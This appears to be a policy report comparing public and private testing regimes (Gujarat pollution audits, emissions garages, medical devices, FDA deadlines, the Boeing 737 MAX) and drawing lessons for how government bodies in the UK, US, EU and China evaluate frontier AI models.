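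Only the dirtiest plants cleaned up, so the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. These plants cut their pollution because the regulator was much more likely to punish them severely. Fewer than one in ten of its responses to plants less than 50% over the limit were as severe as a closure notice or an order to cut off electricity, compared with more than seven in ten for plants above ten times the limit. Honest private reports therefore reduced pollution only where a public body was likely to punish the violations they revealed.

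### Why the parts of the reform can't be separated

Every plant in the treatment group got all the changes at once, so the trial can't separate the effects of random assignment, central payment and repeated readings. Fewer than 500 plants were too few to test each part separately. The researchers also doubted that some parts would work alone. Without repeated readings, an auditor paid a flat fee could keep the extra money and still invent results, and repeated readings would be less effective if plants could keep hiring auditors known for leniency.

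The results give some evidence about the individual parts. Reported pollution at the treatment plants fell through the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations just when the accuracy bonus began. That suggests the bonus had an effect of its own, but the researchers didn't assign it at random, so something else that changed at the start of the second year might explain the jump. Auditors at ordinary plants were also more accurate when the engineers had recently re-checked one of their clients, so the risk of a re-check probably matters by itself.

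Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate the reform's costs at $1,300 per plant and its benefits at $7,300, and warn that both figures depend on strong assumptions. They also note that two years may be too short to reveal problems such as engineers colluding with auditors. About 30% of the plants in each group filed no audit report in the first year, and the reform had no clear effect on that share.

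The most important point for AI testing is that private firms continued to do the audits under the reform. The researchers and the regulator centralised the choice of auditor, the payment and the re-checking. Government staff did not replace the private auditors at any plant, so the trial supports central control over choosing and paying testers, but it can't show that a government laboratory would have tested better.

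### Doubling the number of government inspections

*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) describes a second trial that the same economists ran with the same regulator at the same time. They doubled the rate of government inspections at a random group of plants, and inspectors could not choose where the extra visits went.

In an early version of the paper, Duflo and colleagues report that plants in the treatment group were more than twice as likely as the others to be inspected and more than twice as likely to be cited for a violation, which is a success by the usual measures of an agency's activity. But the regulator identified no more extreme polluters than before, and plants' compliance improved only slightly.

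The extra visits did little because they were assigned at random and mostly went to plants that the regulator had decided to leave alone. Duflo and colleagues found that when the regulator was free to choose, half of the plants received fewer than one inspection a year, while those it expected to be dirtiest might receive ten. Even when inspectors on random visits found a violation at a plant the regulator had left alone, it was seldom bad enough for a serious penalty. Using data on 10,000 interactions between plants and the regulator, they estimate that an extra inspection cost a plant about half as much as an ordinary one.

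They also simulated the regulator choosing where to send the same number of inspectors, and found that those visits would reduce pollution three times as much as random ones. This figure depends on a model of how plants and inspectors behave, so it is less certain than the trial's direct result.

Inspectors' discretion over whom to visit was valuable in Gujarat, even though the regulator had poor information about pollution. Better information would have made that discretion more valuable, and honest private audits are one way to get it. People who worry about regulatory capture often want to limit inspectors' discretion, because officials can use it to spare some firms from inspection.

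An AI testing agency with a larger budget could easily repeat the mistake by putting every new model through the same full set of tests. A minor update to a customer-service chatbot would then take up staff who could have been examining a model with new hacking abilities. The agency would do better to concentrate on the models that worry it most and check a few others at random, so that developers can't be sure which models it will ignore.

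The two trials do not show that private auditing works better than public inspection, because they tested different changes. The first changed what auditors gained from telling the truth, while the second changed only how many visits inspectors made. Neither trial paid government inspectors for accuracy or sent engineers to repeat their readings.

### Garages that compete to pass cars

Many American drivers take their cars to a private garage for the official emissions test. A driver whose car fails can try another garage next time, so a garage that tests honestly may lose a customer. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013) used 28 million tests from more than 11,000 garages in New York State to see whether competition makes garages more lenient.

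Garages with more rivals nearby passed more cars and were more likely to lose the customers whose cars they failed. The state restricted what garages could charge, so leniency was one of the few ways they could compete for customers.

This evidence is weaker than the Gujarat trial because nobody assigned rival garages at random, and districts with many garages may differ from other districts in ways the statistics don't capture. The researchers also had to infer leniency from pass rates, whereas the engineers in Gujarat measured the pollution again. But an earlier paper on the same kind of testing, *Ethical Spillovers in Firms* (Pierce and Snyder, 2008), found that inspectors who worked at several garages adjusted their pass rates to the garage they were in, much as the same audit firms in Gujarat tested more strictly in one setting than in another.

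The two cases also give a little evidence about which parts of the Gujarat reform mattered. New York regulated the price of a test too, but drivers could still choose the garage, and leniency persisted. Setting the auditor's fee is therefore unlikely to be enough while the client can switch auditors.

An AI evaluator with only one or two large clients could face much more pressure to be lenient than a garage, which risks just one small fee when it fails a car. But the evaluator may also have sceptical readers, such as hospitals, who give it a reason to be strict, while almost nobody except the state reads a car's emissions certificate.

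### Medical devices in Europe and the United States

Medical device regulation allows a comparison of private and public checking. *Postmarket Surveillance of Medical Devices* explains that in the European Union, private, for-profit companies called notified bodies certify devices, and national authorities oversee those companies. Each manufacturer chooses and pays its notified body. In the United States, the FDA itself decides whether a high-risk device can be sold.

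Hwang, Sokolov and colleagues (2016), in *Comparison of Rates of Safety Issues and Reporting of Trial Outcomes*, followed 309 new devices that notified bodies had approved between 2005 and 2010, searching for safety alerts and recalls up to January 2016. Most of the devices (245, according to Healthcare in Europe's *Medical device regulation in the EU and US needs urgent reform*) were for the heart and blood vessels.

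| | Approved first in the EU | Approved first in the US |
|---|---|---|
| Devices | 232 | 77 |
| Devices with a safety alert or recall | 62 | 11 |
| Share | 27% | 14% |

Hwang and colleagues found that devices approved first in the EU had alerts and recalls at 2.9 times the rate of devices approved first in the US, after adjusting for differences such as device type, company size and time on the market. The plausible range for the true ratio is wide, from 1.4 to 6.2, because only 11 of the devices approved first in the US had an alert or recall.

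The groups are less alike than they appear in the table. Every device in the sample had European approval, so the 77 that reached the US market first had passed both systems. Of the 232 in the other group, 103 had no American approval. Some of their makers may have expected the FDA to refuse, and others may have chosen Europe first because their device was more experimental. The adjustments can't fully remove such differences.

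Recalls are also an awkward measure of how well a regulator works. *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices Undergoing US Food and Drug Administration 510(k) Clearance and Premarket Approval* compares two American routes to market. Premarket approval, the stricter route, is for the riskiest devices. The easier route, 510(k), requires a maker to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already sold. Devices with premarket approval had 2.7 times the recall rate of 510(k) devices, and 7.3 times the rate of the most serious recalls. A faulty heart valve does more harm than a faulty bandage, and regulators presumably watch it more closely, so the higher rates don't mean that strict review makes devices dangerous.

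Even if the European system did let through more unsafe devices, the reason may be that it applied a different standard of evidence from the American system, rather than that its notified bodies were privately owned. The FDA might have approved the same devices under the European rules. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need public and private reviewers to judge the same devices by the same standard.

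European patients did get new devices sooner. Wild, Erdös and Zechmeister (2014), in *Contrasting clinical evidence for market authorisation of cardio-vascular devices*, looked at 27 devices for heart and blood vessel disease that had recently gone on sale in Europe. Only seven also had American approval, which came three to seven years later. But earlier approval may have helped European patients less than those dates suggest. One of the researchers behind the 309-device study suggested, in TCTMD's *Medical Devices Approved More Quickly in EU Face More Safety Alerts*, that European doctors were waiting for the American trial results before recommending a device. If so, the European system was relying on tests that the American regulator required.

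It is easier to show that the private system is secretive than to show how it affects safety. Wild and colleagues could not find out what clinical evidence the notified bodies had seen, so they used Austrian assessments from about the same time. *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform in the United States and the European Union?*, a review of earlier research, describes a study that asked the makers of 192 devices named in British safety alerts for basic information, including who had approved the device and on what evidence. Four replied with the data. *Scoping review on regulation, implementation and postmarket surveillance of medical devices* quotes an email in which one notified body described its role as "working on behalf of the manufacturer" and treated the clinical data as commercially sensitive.

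Publication was also poor for the 75 most innovative devices in the 309-device study. Makers or researchers had published the results of the main trial for only 37 of them. Without published results, other evaluators cannot check the evidence behind a certificate. This would be a serious weakness in AI testing, where the evidence for many methods is still disputed.

### Europe's stricter rules and the FDA's private reviewers

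A new EU medical device regulation took effect in May 2021, after scandals over faulty breast implants and metal hip joints. It required notified bodies to qualify again under closer supervision and makers to supply more clinical evidence. Panels of outside experts now examine that evidence for some of the riskiest devices. Makers can still choose and pay their notified body.

It is too early to say how much difference this has made. Lawmakers allowed many older devices to stay on sale under their old certificates until 2027 or 2028, so products from both systems are on the market, and the newest ones have had little time to fail. The scoping review cites 2023 research concluding that a European certificate shows compliance with the law but doesn't guarantee that a device works. A drop in recalls over the next few years would be encouraging, but it wouldn't show which of the changes caused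 it.

*From Registry to Reality*, a 2025 commentary, describes the evidence behind American premarket approval as inconsistent and often based on substitute measures instead of patients' health. Only a minority of makers have to run randomised, blinded trials. The Hwang study therefore compares a weak private system with a stronger public one that is still far from ideal.

The FDA also uses private reviewers. A 1997 law lets makers of many low-risk and moderate-risk devices, but not the riskiest ones, send their 510(k) application to an accredited private organisation that they choose and pay. The organisation reviews the evidence and sends a recommendation to the FDA, which then has 30 days to decide.

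This arrangement looks like the European one, except that the private reviewer can't grant the approval. In theory that should limit leniency, since an FDA reviewer can catch a poor recommendation, but it also limits the savings. FDA staff often repeated much of the private review, so companies had little reason to pay for it, and relatively few used the programme. In an agreement with industry that took effect in 2017, the FDA agreed to stop routinely repeating these reviews.

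Nobody has assigned applications at random to private and government reviewers, so we can't tell from the programme which are better. A simple comparison of recall rates would be misleading, because companies decide which devices go to a private reviewer. But the FDA's experience points to a problem for any AI regulator planning to accredit evaluators. If the regulator repeats every test, it gains little capacity, but if it repeats none, it has to trust firms that depend on the developers. Gujarat's engineers repeated one reading in five, chosen at random, which seems a sensible compromise.

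### Drugs approved just before a deadline

Public reviewers also work under pressure, and the FDA's deadlines are the best-studied example. A 1992 law let the agency collect fees from drug companies in return for faster reviews. It had to finish at least 90% of reviews within 12 months (later 10) for standard drugs and 6 months for urgently needed ones, or risk losing fee money.

Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2011), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, examined the timing of 1,034 drug approvals between 1950 and 2008. After a law set a six-month deadline for urgent drugs, the FDA was about eight times as likely to approve a pending urgent drug in the sixth month as in the fourth. Two months after the deadline, the approval rate had fallen almost twelvefold. Approvals showed no such peak before the law.

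Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn reported in 2008 that drugs approved shortly before a deadline had more safety problems later. FDA economists found errors in their data, and Carpenter found errors in the FDA's data. According to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*, the gap remained after the figures were corrected. Of 88 drugs approved near a deadline between 1993 and 2005, 15% later received the most severe type of safety warning or left the market, compared with 5% of 226 other drugs. Those percentages represent only about 13 and 11 drugs, so reclassifying a few could change the result noticeably.

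The later paper covers drugs approved up to 2007. Compared with other drugs, those approved in the last two months before a deadline had 3.3 times the odds of a new severe warning and 6.9 times the odds of being withdrawn for safety reasons. Odds ratios can make a difference in risk sound larger than it is. If 5% of the other drugs received such a warning, about 15% of those approved just before a deadline would have.

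One alternative explanation is that risky drugs take longer to review, so more of them are still waiting when the deadline approaches. Carpenter and colleagues tried to account for this by comparing the drugs with others that had spent a similar time in review before the deadlines existed, and got similar results. They suggest instead that reviewers cut short the final discussions about warnings and how to manage known risks. A missed deadline is visible at once, unlike a bad approval, which may take years to come to light, if it ever does.

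Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli reject the finding in *Time Enough for Safety*, arguing that the analysis left out obvious differences between drugs and still contained clear errors. After correcting the data and adding variables, they found no reliable link between deadlines and safety problems. The FDA has an interest in that conclusion, since its own decisions are in question, but the small number of withdrawals makes the original estimates fragile. The evidence that deadlines changed the timing of the FDA's decisions is much stronger than the evidence that they made those decisions worse.

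Reviewers may also rush when no law requires it. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) found, in data from the United States, the EU, Japan, China and South Korea, that drug approvals surge in December, at the end of each month and before national holidays. In a summary of the work, Cohen and colleagues put December's share of all approvals at 18.6%, compared with 8.3% if approvals were spread evenly over the year. *FDA rush to meet drug approval deadlines doubles adverse patient effects*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that end-of-year approvals in the United States between 1980 and 2016 were associated with twice as many adverse effects.

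Cohen and colleagues call this "desk-clearing," meaning that officials want to finish a certain amount of work by a natural stopping point and check the last few cases less carefully. The explanation is plausible, and the pattern appears in several countries with different agencies. However, companies influence when their applications arrive, so December's drugs may differ from the rest.

None of these studies compares the FDA with a private reviewer, who would also want to finish work before the holidays. But they show that independence from the client doesn't protect a tester from time pressure. An AI agency that had to judge each model within a few days would face far more time pressure than the FDA, especially if ministers blamed it for delays. Deadlines can still be worthwhile, because slow decisions also do harm. An agency that has to meet one could approve a model for limited use when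 time runs out and keep testing.

### Who controlled the tester

The table sets out who controlled the testers in each case. In the last three rows the "tester" reviews evidence that the company supplies.

| Setting | Tester | Who chose the tester | Who paid | Who checked the tester |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat audits, old rules | Private auditor | The plant | The plant | The state regulator, mostly on paper |
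| Gujarat audits, new rules | Private auditor | Researchers, at random | A central fund | Engineers from independent colleges |
| Gujarat inspections | State inspectors | The state regulator | The state | The state regulator |
| New York emissions tests | Private garage | The driver | The driver | The state |
| EU medical devices | Notified body | The manufacturer | The manufacturer | National authorities |
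| FDA's accredited reviewers | Private organisation | The manufacturer | The manufacturer | The FDA, which also makes the decision |
| FDA review of drugs and high-risk devices | FDA staff | The law | Public funds and company fees | Congress and the courts |

There is a strong case for taking the choice of tester away from the client, based on a randomised trial and supported by the New York data. The European device results also fit, but they add only a little because so many other things differed between the two systems. Nothing here suggests that the tester has to be a public employee. The Gujarat auditors were private, profit-seeking firms, and they became much more honest when honesty became profitable.

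Re-checking is nearly as well supported, but it requires a measurement that a second tester can repeat. The engineers in Gujarat could return to the same chimney ten days later with the same kind of equipment. An AI evaluator can repeat a benchmark with the same version of the model and the same software, but can't repeat a red-teaming exercise as exactly. Two careful evaluators may also disagree about whether a model is safe enough. Paying evaluators for agreeing with a re-check would work badly in these cases, because it would reward them for predicting the other team's opinion.

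Where re-checks are possible, they needn't be expensive. Suppose six leading developers each released a model every two months, making 36 models a year. Repeating the tests on a random 20% of them would mean about seven re-checks a year, and each developer would have a 74% chance of facing at least one in that year. A central body could organise this without employing most of the testers.

A trial of whole AI testing regimes would be much harder to run. With only six leading developers, a researcher could put three under a single agency and three under several evaluators, but one unusually careful company could decide the result. Comparing countries wouldn't help much, since developers tend to sell the same model everywhere. If a British institute found a fault and the developer fixed it, users in a country with no testing would benefit too. There is also no equivalent of the chimney reading.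 For rare and severe harms, nobody can measure afterwards how dangerous a model was, so researchers would have to count reported incidents, which has the same problems as counting recalls.

Trials of individual features are more realistic. For example, thousands of companies use AI to screen job applicants. A government could randomly assign auditors to half of them, let the other half choose their own, and give both groups of auditors some systems in which researchers had planted faults. Within a year or two, that would show whether the Gujarat result holds for people who test software.

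## Comparisons across high-risk industries

Other industries already divide testing between public and private bodies. Stein and colleagues examined nine audit regimes, eight in the United States and one in the EU, which covers large online platforms. For each one, they asked who develops the audit method, who collects the evidence and who judges it. In nuclear cybersecurity, public bodies take part in all three steps. For radio devices such as phones and routers, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and public bodies check the auditors.

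### Rating the industries

To explain these differences, Stein and colleagues rated each industry high, medium or low on several measures:

- Severity is the harm an accident could do to outsiders, taken from the UK government's National Risk Register.
- Uncertainty depends on how long the industry's international technical standards are and how many are still being drafted.
- The cost of verification depends on how invasive the tests are. A simulation counts as low, and an experiment in real conditions as high.
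- Sensitivity reflects the strictest secrecy rules that apply to the information an auditor needs.
- Market concentration is the sum of the squares of the firms' market shares. For AI, the researchers assumed two firms with 25% each and four with 12.5% each, which gives 1,875. Anything above 1,000 counts as high.

They call the first four together "criticality". In the table, 3 means high and 1 means low, and the total is the sum of those four ratings.

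| Regime | Severity | Uncertainty | Verification cost | Sensitivity | Total | Market concentration | Rank by public involvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear plant cybersecurity | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 10 | 3 | 1 |
| Aviation | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| Medical software | 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 9 | 1 | 3 |
| Large online platforms | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 7 | 3 | 4 |
| Defence contractors' cybersecurity | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 7 | 3 | 5 |
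| Power grid cybersecurity | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 8 | 2 | 6 |
| Radio devices | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 7 | 1 | 7 |
| Company accounts | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 1 | 8 |
| Securities ratings | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 9 |

Public bodies do the most in the three regimes with the highest totals. Industry concentration helps explain the middle of the table, because an agency can examine a few large firms itself but can't test every new radio device.

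The pattern is much clearer at the ends than in the middle, where it depends on some odd ratings. Medical software counts as a severe risk because of a Risk Register entry on accidents with dangerous goods. That entry lists a limited impact and a likelihood of 1–5%, which should count as low under the researchers' cut-offs. A low rating would reduce medical software's score to 7, the same as radio devices. Defence contracting counts as highly concentrated although its listed index is only 176. For radio devices, the audit information is described as "less sensitive" in the main text but rated high in the appendix.

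### From common practice to good practice

Stein and colleagues say that they describe what regimes do in nine industries, and that they don't measure whether the regimes work or what caused them. To give advice, they assume that a regime works well when its auditors' qualities suit the industry's risks. That is plausible, but the industries could also have adopted their arrangements for political reasons and kept them out of habit, and the researchers accept that history shaped every case.

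Some of the association may also exist because the way an industry is tested affects its ratings. A regulator that does its own testing can choose invasive tests, which give the industry a high rating for verification cost. Governments also write the secrecy rules that determine the sensitivity rating.

Stein and colleagues report no major differences between the American regimes and their European counterparts, but medical devices are a clear exception. A heart valve carries the same risks in both places, yet a public agency approves it in the United States and a private company does in Europe. This suggests that the nature of the risk leaves governments considerable choice about who evaluates a product.

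The ratings don't show where AI belongs either. Its average score across the study's seven measures, which also include scarce skills and public attention, ranges from 1.7 to 2.86, depending on how dangerous and concentrated the industry turns out to be. Accounting averages 1.43 and nuclear cybersecurity 2.66. AI could therefore resemble either one, and people who disagree about its dangers will draw opposite conclusions from the same ratings.

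### Two AI tests, two answers

The study is more useful for choosing who should run a particular test. Stein and colleagues propose three steps:

1. Ask how critical the test is. If the possible harm is severe or poorly understood, or if checking is expensive or needs secret information, the auditor must be independent of the developer.
2. Ask who has the staff, skills and access to do the work efficiently, or could acquire them. Private firms become more attractive when there are many tests to run and none needs sensitive information.
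3. Choose the type of auditor that fits both answers.

To run a public benchmark of school and university questions, an auditor needs only the developer's ordinary interface. The procedure is standardised, the questions are already public, and many firms employ engineers who can do the work. The three steps therefore lead to private auditors under public oversight. They might even allow the developer to select the auditor, though the Gujarat trial is a good reason to have somebody else choose.

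An adversarial test might examine whether a model could help somebody build a biological weapon. A missed danger could be catastrophic, and experts disagree about how large the risk is. The testers may need to examine the model's internal workings or remove its safeguards, and a leaked report could help an attacker. The test needs both biologists and machine-learning specialists, but only a few developers make models that require it, so the number of tests is manageable. For this test, the steps lead to evaluation by a public body or by experts it appoints. Stein and colleagues suggest a joint team of officials, appointed experts and senior staff from the developer.

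Even the second answer requires only an independent evaluator with permission to handle secrets, which could be an appointed university laboratory instead of a single government agency. If one agency ran both tests, it would also spend scarce staff on a benchmark that almost anyone could run.

### How many people would it take?

Stein and colleagues also estimated how many public employees work on audits in each industry. They divided each estimate by the industry's revenue and multiplied the result by $25 billion, their figure for the US generative AI industry in 2024. The last column extends their ranges to an industry four times as large.

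| Regime | Public audit staff | Scaled to $25 billion | Scaled to $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear plant cybersecurity | 40 | 1,250–2,000 | 5,000–8,000 |
| Aviation | 1,800 | 600–900 | 2,400–3,600 |
| Power grid cybersecurity | Under 30 | 250–400 | 1,000–1,600 |
| Medical devices | 1,200 | 100–200 | 400–800 |

The aviation estimate uses about 1,800 staff and $63 billion of revenue, or 28.9 people per billion dollars. Applying that ratio to $25 billion of AI revenue gives 723 people, the middle of the estimated range. AI revenue has grown severalfold since 2024. If the industry now earns $100 billion a year, the same ratio gives about 2,900 people, more than the 1,800 counted for aviation.

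They caution that the estimate is "simplistic" and that a larger AI industry doesn't necessarily need more audits. Revenue can double because more people subscribe to the same chatbot, which adds no new model to test.

The inputs are also unreliable. The aviation count assumes that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) divides its staff equally among the tasks listed in its workforce plan. About three-quarters of those staff belong to a service that mostly oversees airlines, pilots and mechanics, but the revenue figure is for commercial aircraft manufacturing. The nuclear cybersecurity count is divided by what plants spend on cybersecurity, a very small market, which turns 40 people into as many as 2,000. The accounting count consists of two posts at the Securities and Exchange Commission and omits the staff of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the auditors,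 so private auditing appears to need almost no public supervision.

Estimating staff from the tests themselves seems more sensible. Stein and colleagues asked eleven people from AI companies, regulators, universities and nonprofits how much staff time each test of one model would need within a few years if AI proved highly critical. A set of automated benchmarks would take one to three people for a week, and expert red-teaming would take 10 to 100 people for a month. If six developers released 36 models a year between them, the benchmarks would occupy at most about two full-time staff, and the red-teaming between 30 and 300. This range is also very wide, but the estimate grows with the number of models instead of their sales. Most of the staff would be needed for the few difficult tests, which an agency could limit to the most capable models.

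### Aviation: who actually checked the 737 MAX?

Aviation ranks second for public involvement, and every new aircraft design needs the FAA's approval. But the FAA lets manufacturers' employees do much of the checking on its behalf. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), four manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification activities for their own aircraft in 2018.

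The FAA was supposed to delegate routine, well-understood items so that it could examine new or safety-critical ones itself. On the 737 MAX, it delegated 28 of 87 tasks to Boeing in 2013. By November 2016, four months before approval, it had delegated 79 of 91. An FAA office of about 45 people, 24 of them engineers, oversaw about 1,500 Boeing employees who acted as the agency's representatives.

The Boeing 737 MAX had new software, called MCAS, that automatically pushed the aircraft's nose down in certain conditions. The FAA at first kept the safety documents on MCAS for its own review but later delegated that review. MCAS contributed to two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, that killed 346 people. An international panel that the FAA commissioned concluded that FAA specialists would probably have spotted the danger if they had known the details of MCAS.

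Boeing's representatives had better access to those details, but Boeing paid and supervised them. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of the representatives surveyed said they had experienced "undue pressure". Individual representatives had once dealt regularly with a contact at the FAA, but a new system placed Boeing managers between them and the agency's engineers, partly to save the FAA time. The committee found that representatives had several times raised a concern inside Boeing without telling the FAA, because no rule required them to. The committee's summary, *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020), adds that Boeing withheld the result of a simulator test in which one of its pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS. Federal guidelines assumed a response within four seconds.

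Democratic staff wrote the committee's report, but the Department of Transportation's inspector general also found that Boeing's representatives were not independent enough. The inspector general found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process, so the fault lay partly in the process itself.

Pressure also affected the FAA's own staff. The committee describes managers who overruled the agency's technical experts in Boeing's favour in decisions about a rudder cable and lightning protection. More government inspectors would have helped only if their superiors had listened to them.

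Delegation doesn't always fail. Regulators around the world use it, and American airlines had only one passenger death between 2010 and 2018. The committee also examined delegation only at Boeing. But the case undermines the use of aviation as a model of public testing, and it changes how the staffing estimate should be read. The FAA's 1,800 people could cover the industry only because thousands of company employees did much of the work. An AI agency staffed at the scaled-down number would have to either delegate in the same way or do far fewer checks.

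The FAA later took back another task, the final check of each finished plane, for the 737 MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. Funk (2026) reports in *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy* that from September 2025 Boeing and government inspectors alternated weeks doing these checks. Their findings were similar, and in July 2026 the FAA returned the whole task to Boeing.

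Comparing the two sets of findings before delegating was sensible, and an AI agency could do the same with developers' own tests. However, Boeing knew the agency was watching, and the two sides apparently checked different planes, so this was a weaker test than the repeated readings in Gujarat. A final check also would not have caught MCAS, because a plane can match its approved design even when that design is dangerous.

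Closer control also takes time. New legal requirements greatly prolonged certification of the smallest version of the Boeing 737 MAX, which was completed only in August 2026, according to AFP's *US regulators grant long-awaited Boeing 737 MAX 7 certificate* (2026).

### What outside auditors need

Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, ask what makes an outside audit worth having, whoever employs the auditor. They compare 13 audit systems, from children's toys to nursing homes, and identify five conditions:

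- a precise scope
- independence from the firm
- access to the evidence
- professional standards for auditors
- consequences after the audit, such as publication or repairs

An audit by an outsider can still fail these conditions. Raji and colleagues argue that if the firm selects and pays the auditor, decides what the auditor may see and can ignore the result, the audit may be no better than the firm checking itself.

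AI differs most from the other industries in how much access auditors get. Every audit system in the survey gives auditors some right to see confidential information, whereas AI companies have threatened outside researchers with legal action. Trade secrets need not prevent access. For example, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests facial recognition systems through an interface that lets companies keep their models private.

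The same NIST programme also shows the risk of relying on one public tester. For years NIST did not measure whether error rates differed between demographic groups, although it had the access and expertise to do so. It measured this only after *Gender Shades*, an audit by outside researchers, had done so. NIST then found that some groups were up to 100 times more likely than white men to be misidentified.

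Public inspectors also need training and common standards. In one study that Raji and colleagues cite, food safety inspectors who saw the same conditions disagreed 60% of the time on how to apply the health code. A randomised trial found that training and peer review made inspections more accurate and consistent. Teams within an AI agency might disagree just as much, especially where the method is new.

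Raji and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is selective and mostly concerns one condition at a time. They suspect that the conditions depend on each other, so access may help only if the auditor is also independent. The 737 MAX case is consistent with this. Boeing's representatives had the necessary information but lacked independence, and the FAA's more independent engineers didn't have that information.

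## Government AI testing bodies in operation

Britain set up the first state-backed body for testing frontier AI in November 2023, and the United States announced one the same month. The British body is now called the AI Security Institute. The American one began as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because President Trump prefers to call AI "super intelligence". The European Commission's AI Office oversees general-purpose models in the European Union. In China, a central regulator sets the requirements, and companies test their own products or hire a laboratory.

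The British and American budgets in the table come from *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News. It puts the American centre's budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's.

| | UK: AI Security Institute | US: CAISSI | EU: AI Office | China: Cyberspace Administration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | About $80 million a year (2026) | $10 million a year (2026) | Includes about €9 million for outside testing help (2025) | Companies pay for the required tests |
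| Staff | More than 100 technical staff (2025) | Very small (2026) | More than 125, many of them not testers (2025) | Testers mostly work for companies and laboratories |
| Pay | £65,000 to £145,000 for technical posts (2025) | Federal pay bands, with a ceiling near $200,000 (2026) | Commission pay grades, from roughly €4,000 a month | Set by companies and laboratories |
| Legal powers | None over developers | None over developers | Can demand access, order a withdrawal and impose fines (since August 2026) | Can require registration before public launch (since August 2023) |
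| Access to unreleased models | Voluntary, with a 17-day interruption in 2026 | Voluntary | No routine test before release | Through registration |
| Published output | Model tests, a trends report and free software | Few reports since June 2026 | Guidelines and a code of practice (2025) | A national standard (2025) and lists of registered services |
| Stability | New name and narrower focus in 2025 | Lost two directors in 2026 | Based on a 2024 law | Same basic rule since 2023 |

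The United States has most of the leading developers, but its testing centre has far less money than Britain's. The EU has the strongest legal right to examine a model, though it pays its specialists less than the British institute does.

### The UK institute

The British institute belongs to the government's science department, so it answers to a minister. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes its first year of work. It tested whether models could help people carry out chemical, biological or cyber attacks, how they affected individuals and society, how well they could act without supervision, and how easily attackers could get round their safeguards. It planned three levels of testing, with a worrying result at one level leading to the next:

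- Light tests are automated. They take a few days to run, or one to two weeks including checks and a report.
- Standard tests take another one to two weeks. Staff try by hand to draw out a model's abilities, invent new attacks and sometimes bring in experts.
- Elevated tests take several weeks. They include full red-teaming by experts and may include human-uplift studies.

Testing a model that needed all three levels could take well over a month if they were run one after another. Some testers now get only days with a model before release, which is barely enough time for the light tests.

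The institute also acknowledged that its experts usually tried each red-teaming scenario only once, and that nobody yet knew how well the quick tests predicted the results of the slow ones. If a quick test misses a danger, the slower tests that might have found it are never run. For reasons like these, the institute thought the science was too young for it to certify a model as safe.

The AI Security Institute's most distinctive product is probably its record of how AI abilities change over time. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which it published in December 2025, drew on two years of tests on more than 30 models. On cybersecurity tasks suited to an apprentice, the average success rate rose from about 10% in early 2024 to about 50% in 2025. The institute later compared closed models with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro,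 had cyber abilities similar to those of closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

Producing such a series requires running comparable tests on rival companies' models for years. A developer can't do this alone because it has no access to its competitors' unreleased models. But the comparison covers only one kind of ability, and a change in the gap can depend on which open models came out recently. Testers also get better at drawing out a model's abilities, so part of any apparent rise may come from better testing.

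The institute has also paid for research that few small groups could afford. It worked with university researchers to test how well chatbots could persuade people, in a study of nearly 77,000 participants published in Science. The study is good evidence for pooling public money, but the universities' involvement shows that the researchers don't all need to work for the same organization.

*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) calls the institute "highly effective" and reports that it found dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release and attracted good technical staff despite paying less than private companies. The count of vulnerabilities comes from the department that runs the institute and doesn't show how many the developers or another evaluator would have found anyway.

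### How Britain lost its early access

The British institute can test unreleased models only if developers agree. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the institute until American agencies had finished their own reviews. The White House wanted to make sure that American systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to the institute.

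The White House reversed its request in October. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) reports that American developers could again share models without going against the administration's wishes. The interruption lasted 17 days, more than a quarter of the two months that typically separate one laboratory's releases, so a model could easily have gone on sale without a British test.

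The American request had some logic. If a new model can find weaknesses in government computers, each extra organisation with early access adds a risk of leaks, and the computers' owners need time to fix the weaknesses. These reasons would support a short delay for one model better than a general request covering all new models.

More money for the institute would not have prevented the interruption. A British law could require access, but it might not work against companies under pressure from their own government. A company could delay a model's British release by a few weeks, and the institute would still not see the model before its American release. Britain would have more influence over a company that wanted to sell there immediately. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want the institute to rely less on early access and do more to support British testing firms and research on new methods.

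### The US centre in 2026

The American centre has tested models under agreements with their developers. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI gave the centre's parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), access to major models before and after release. The agreements did not require anyone to publish the results and did not cover every leading developer.

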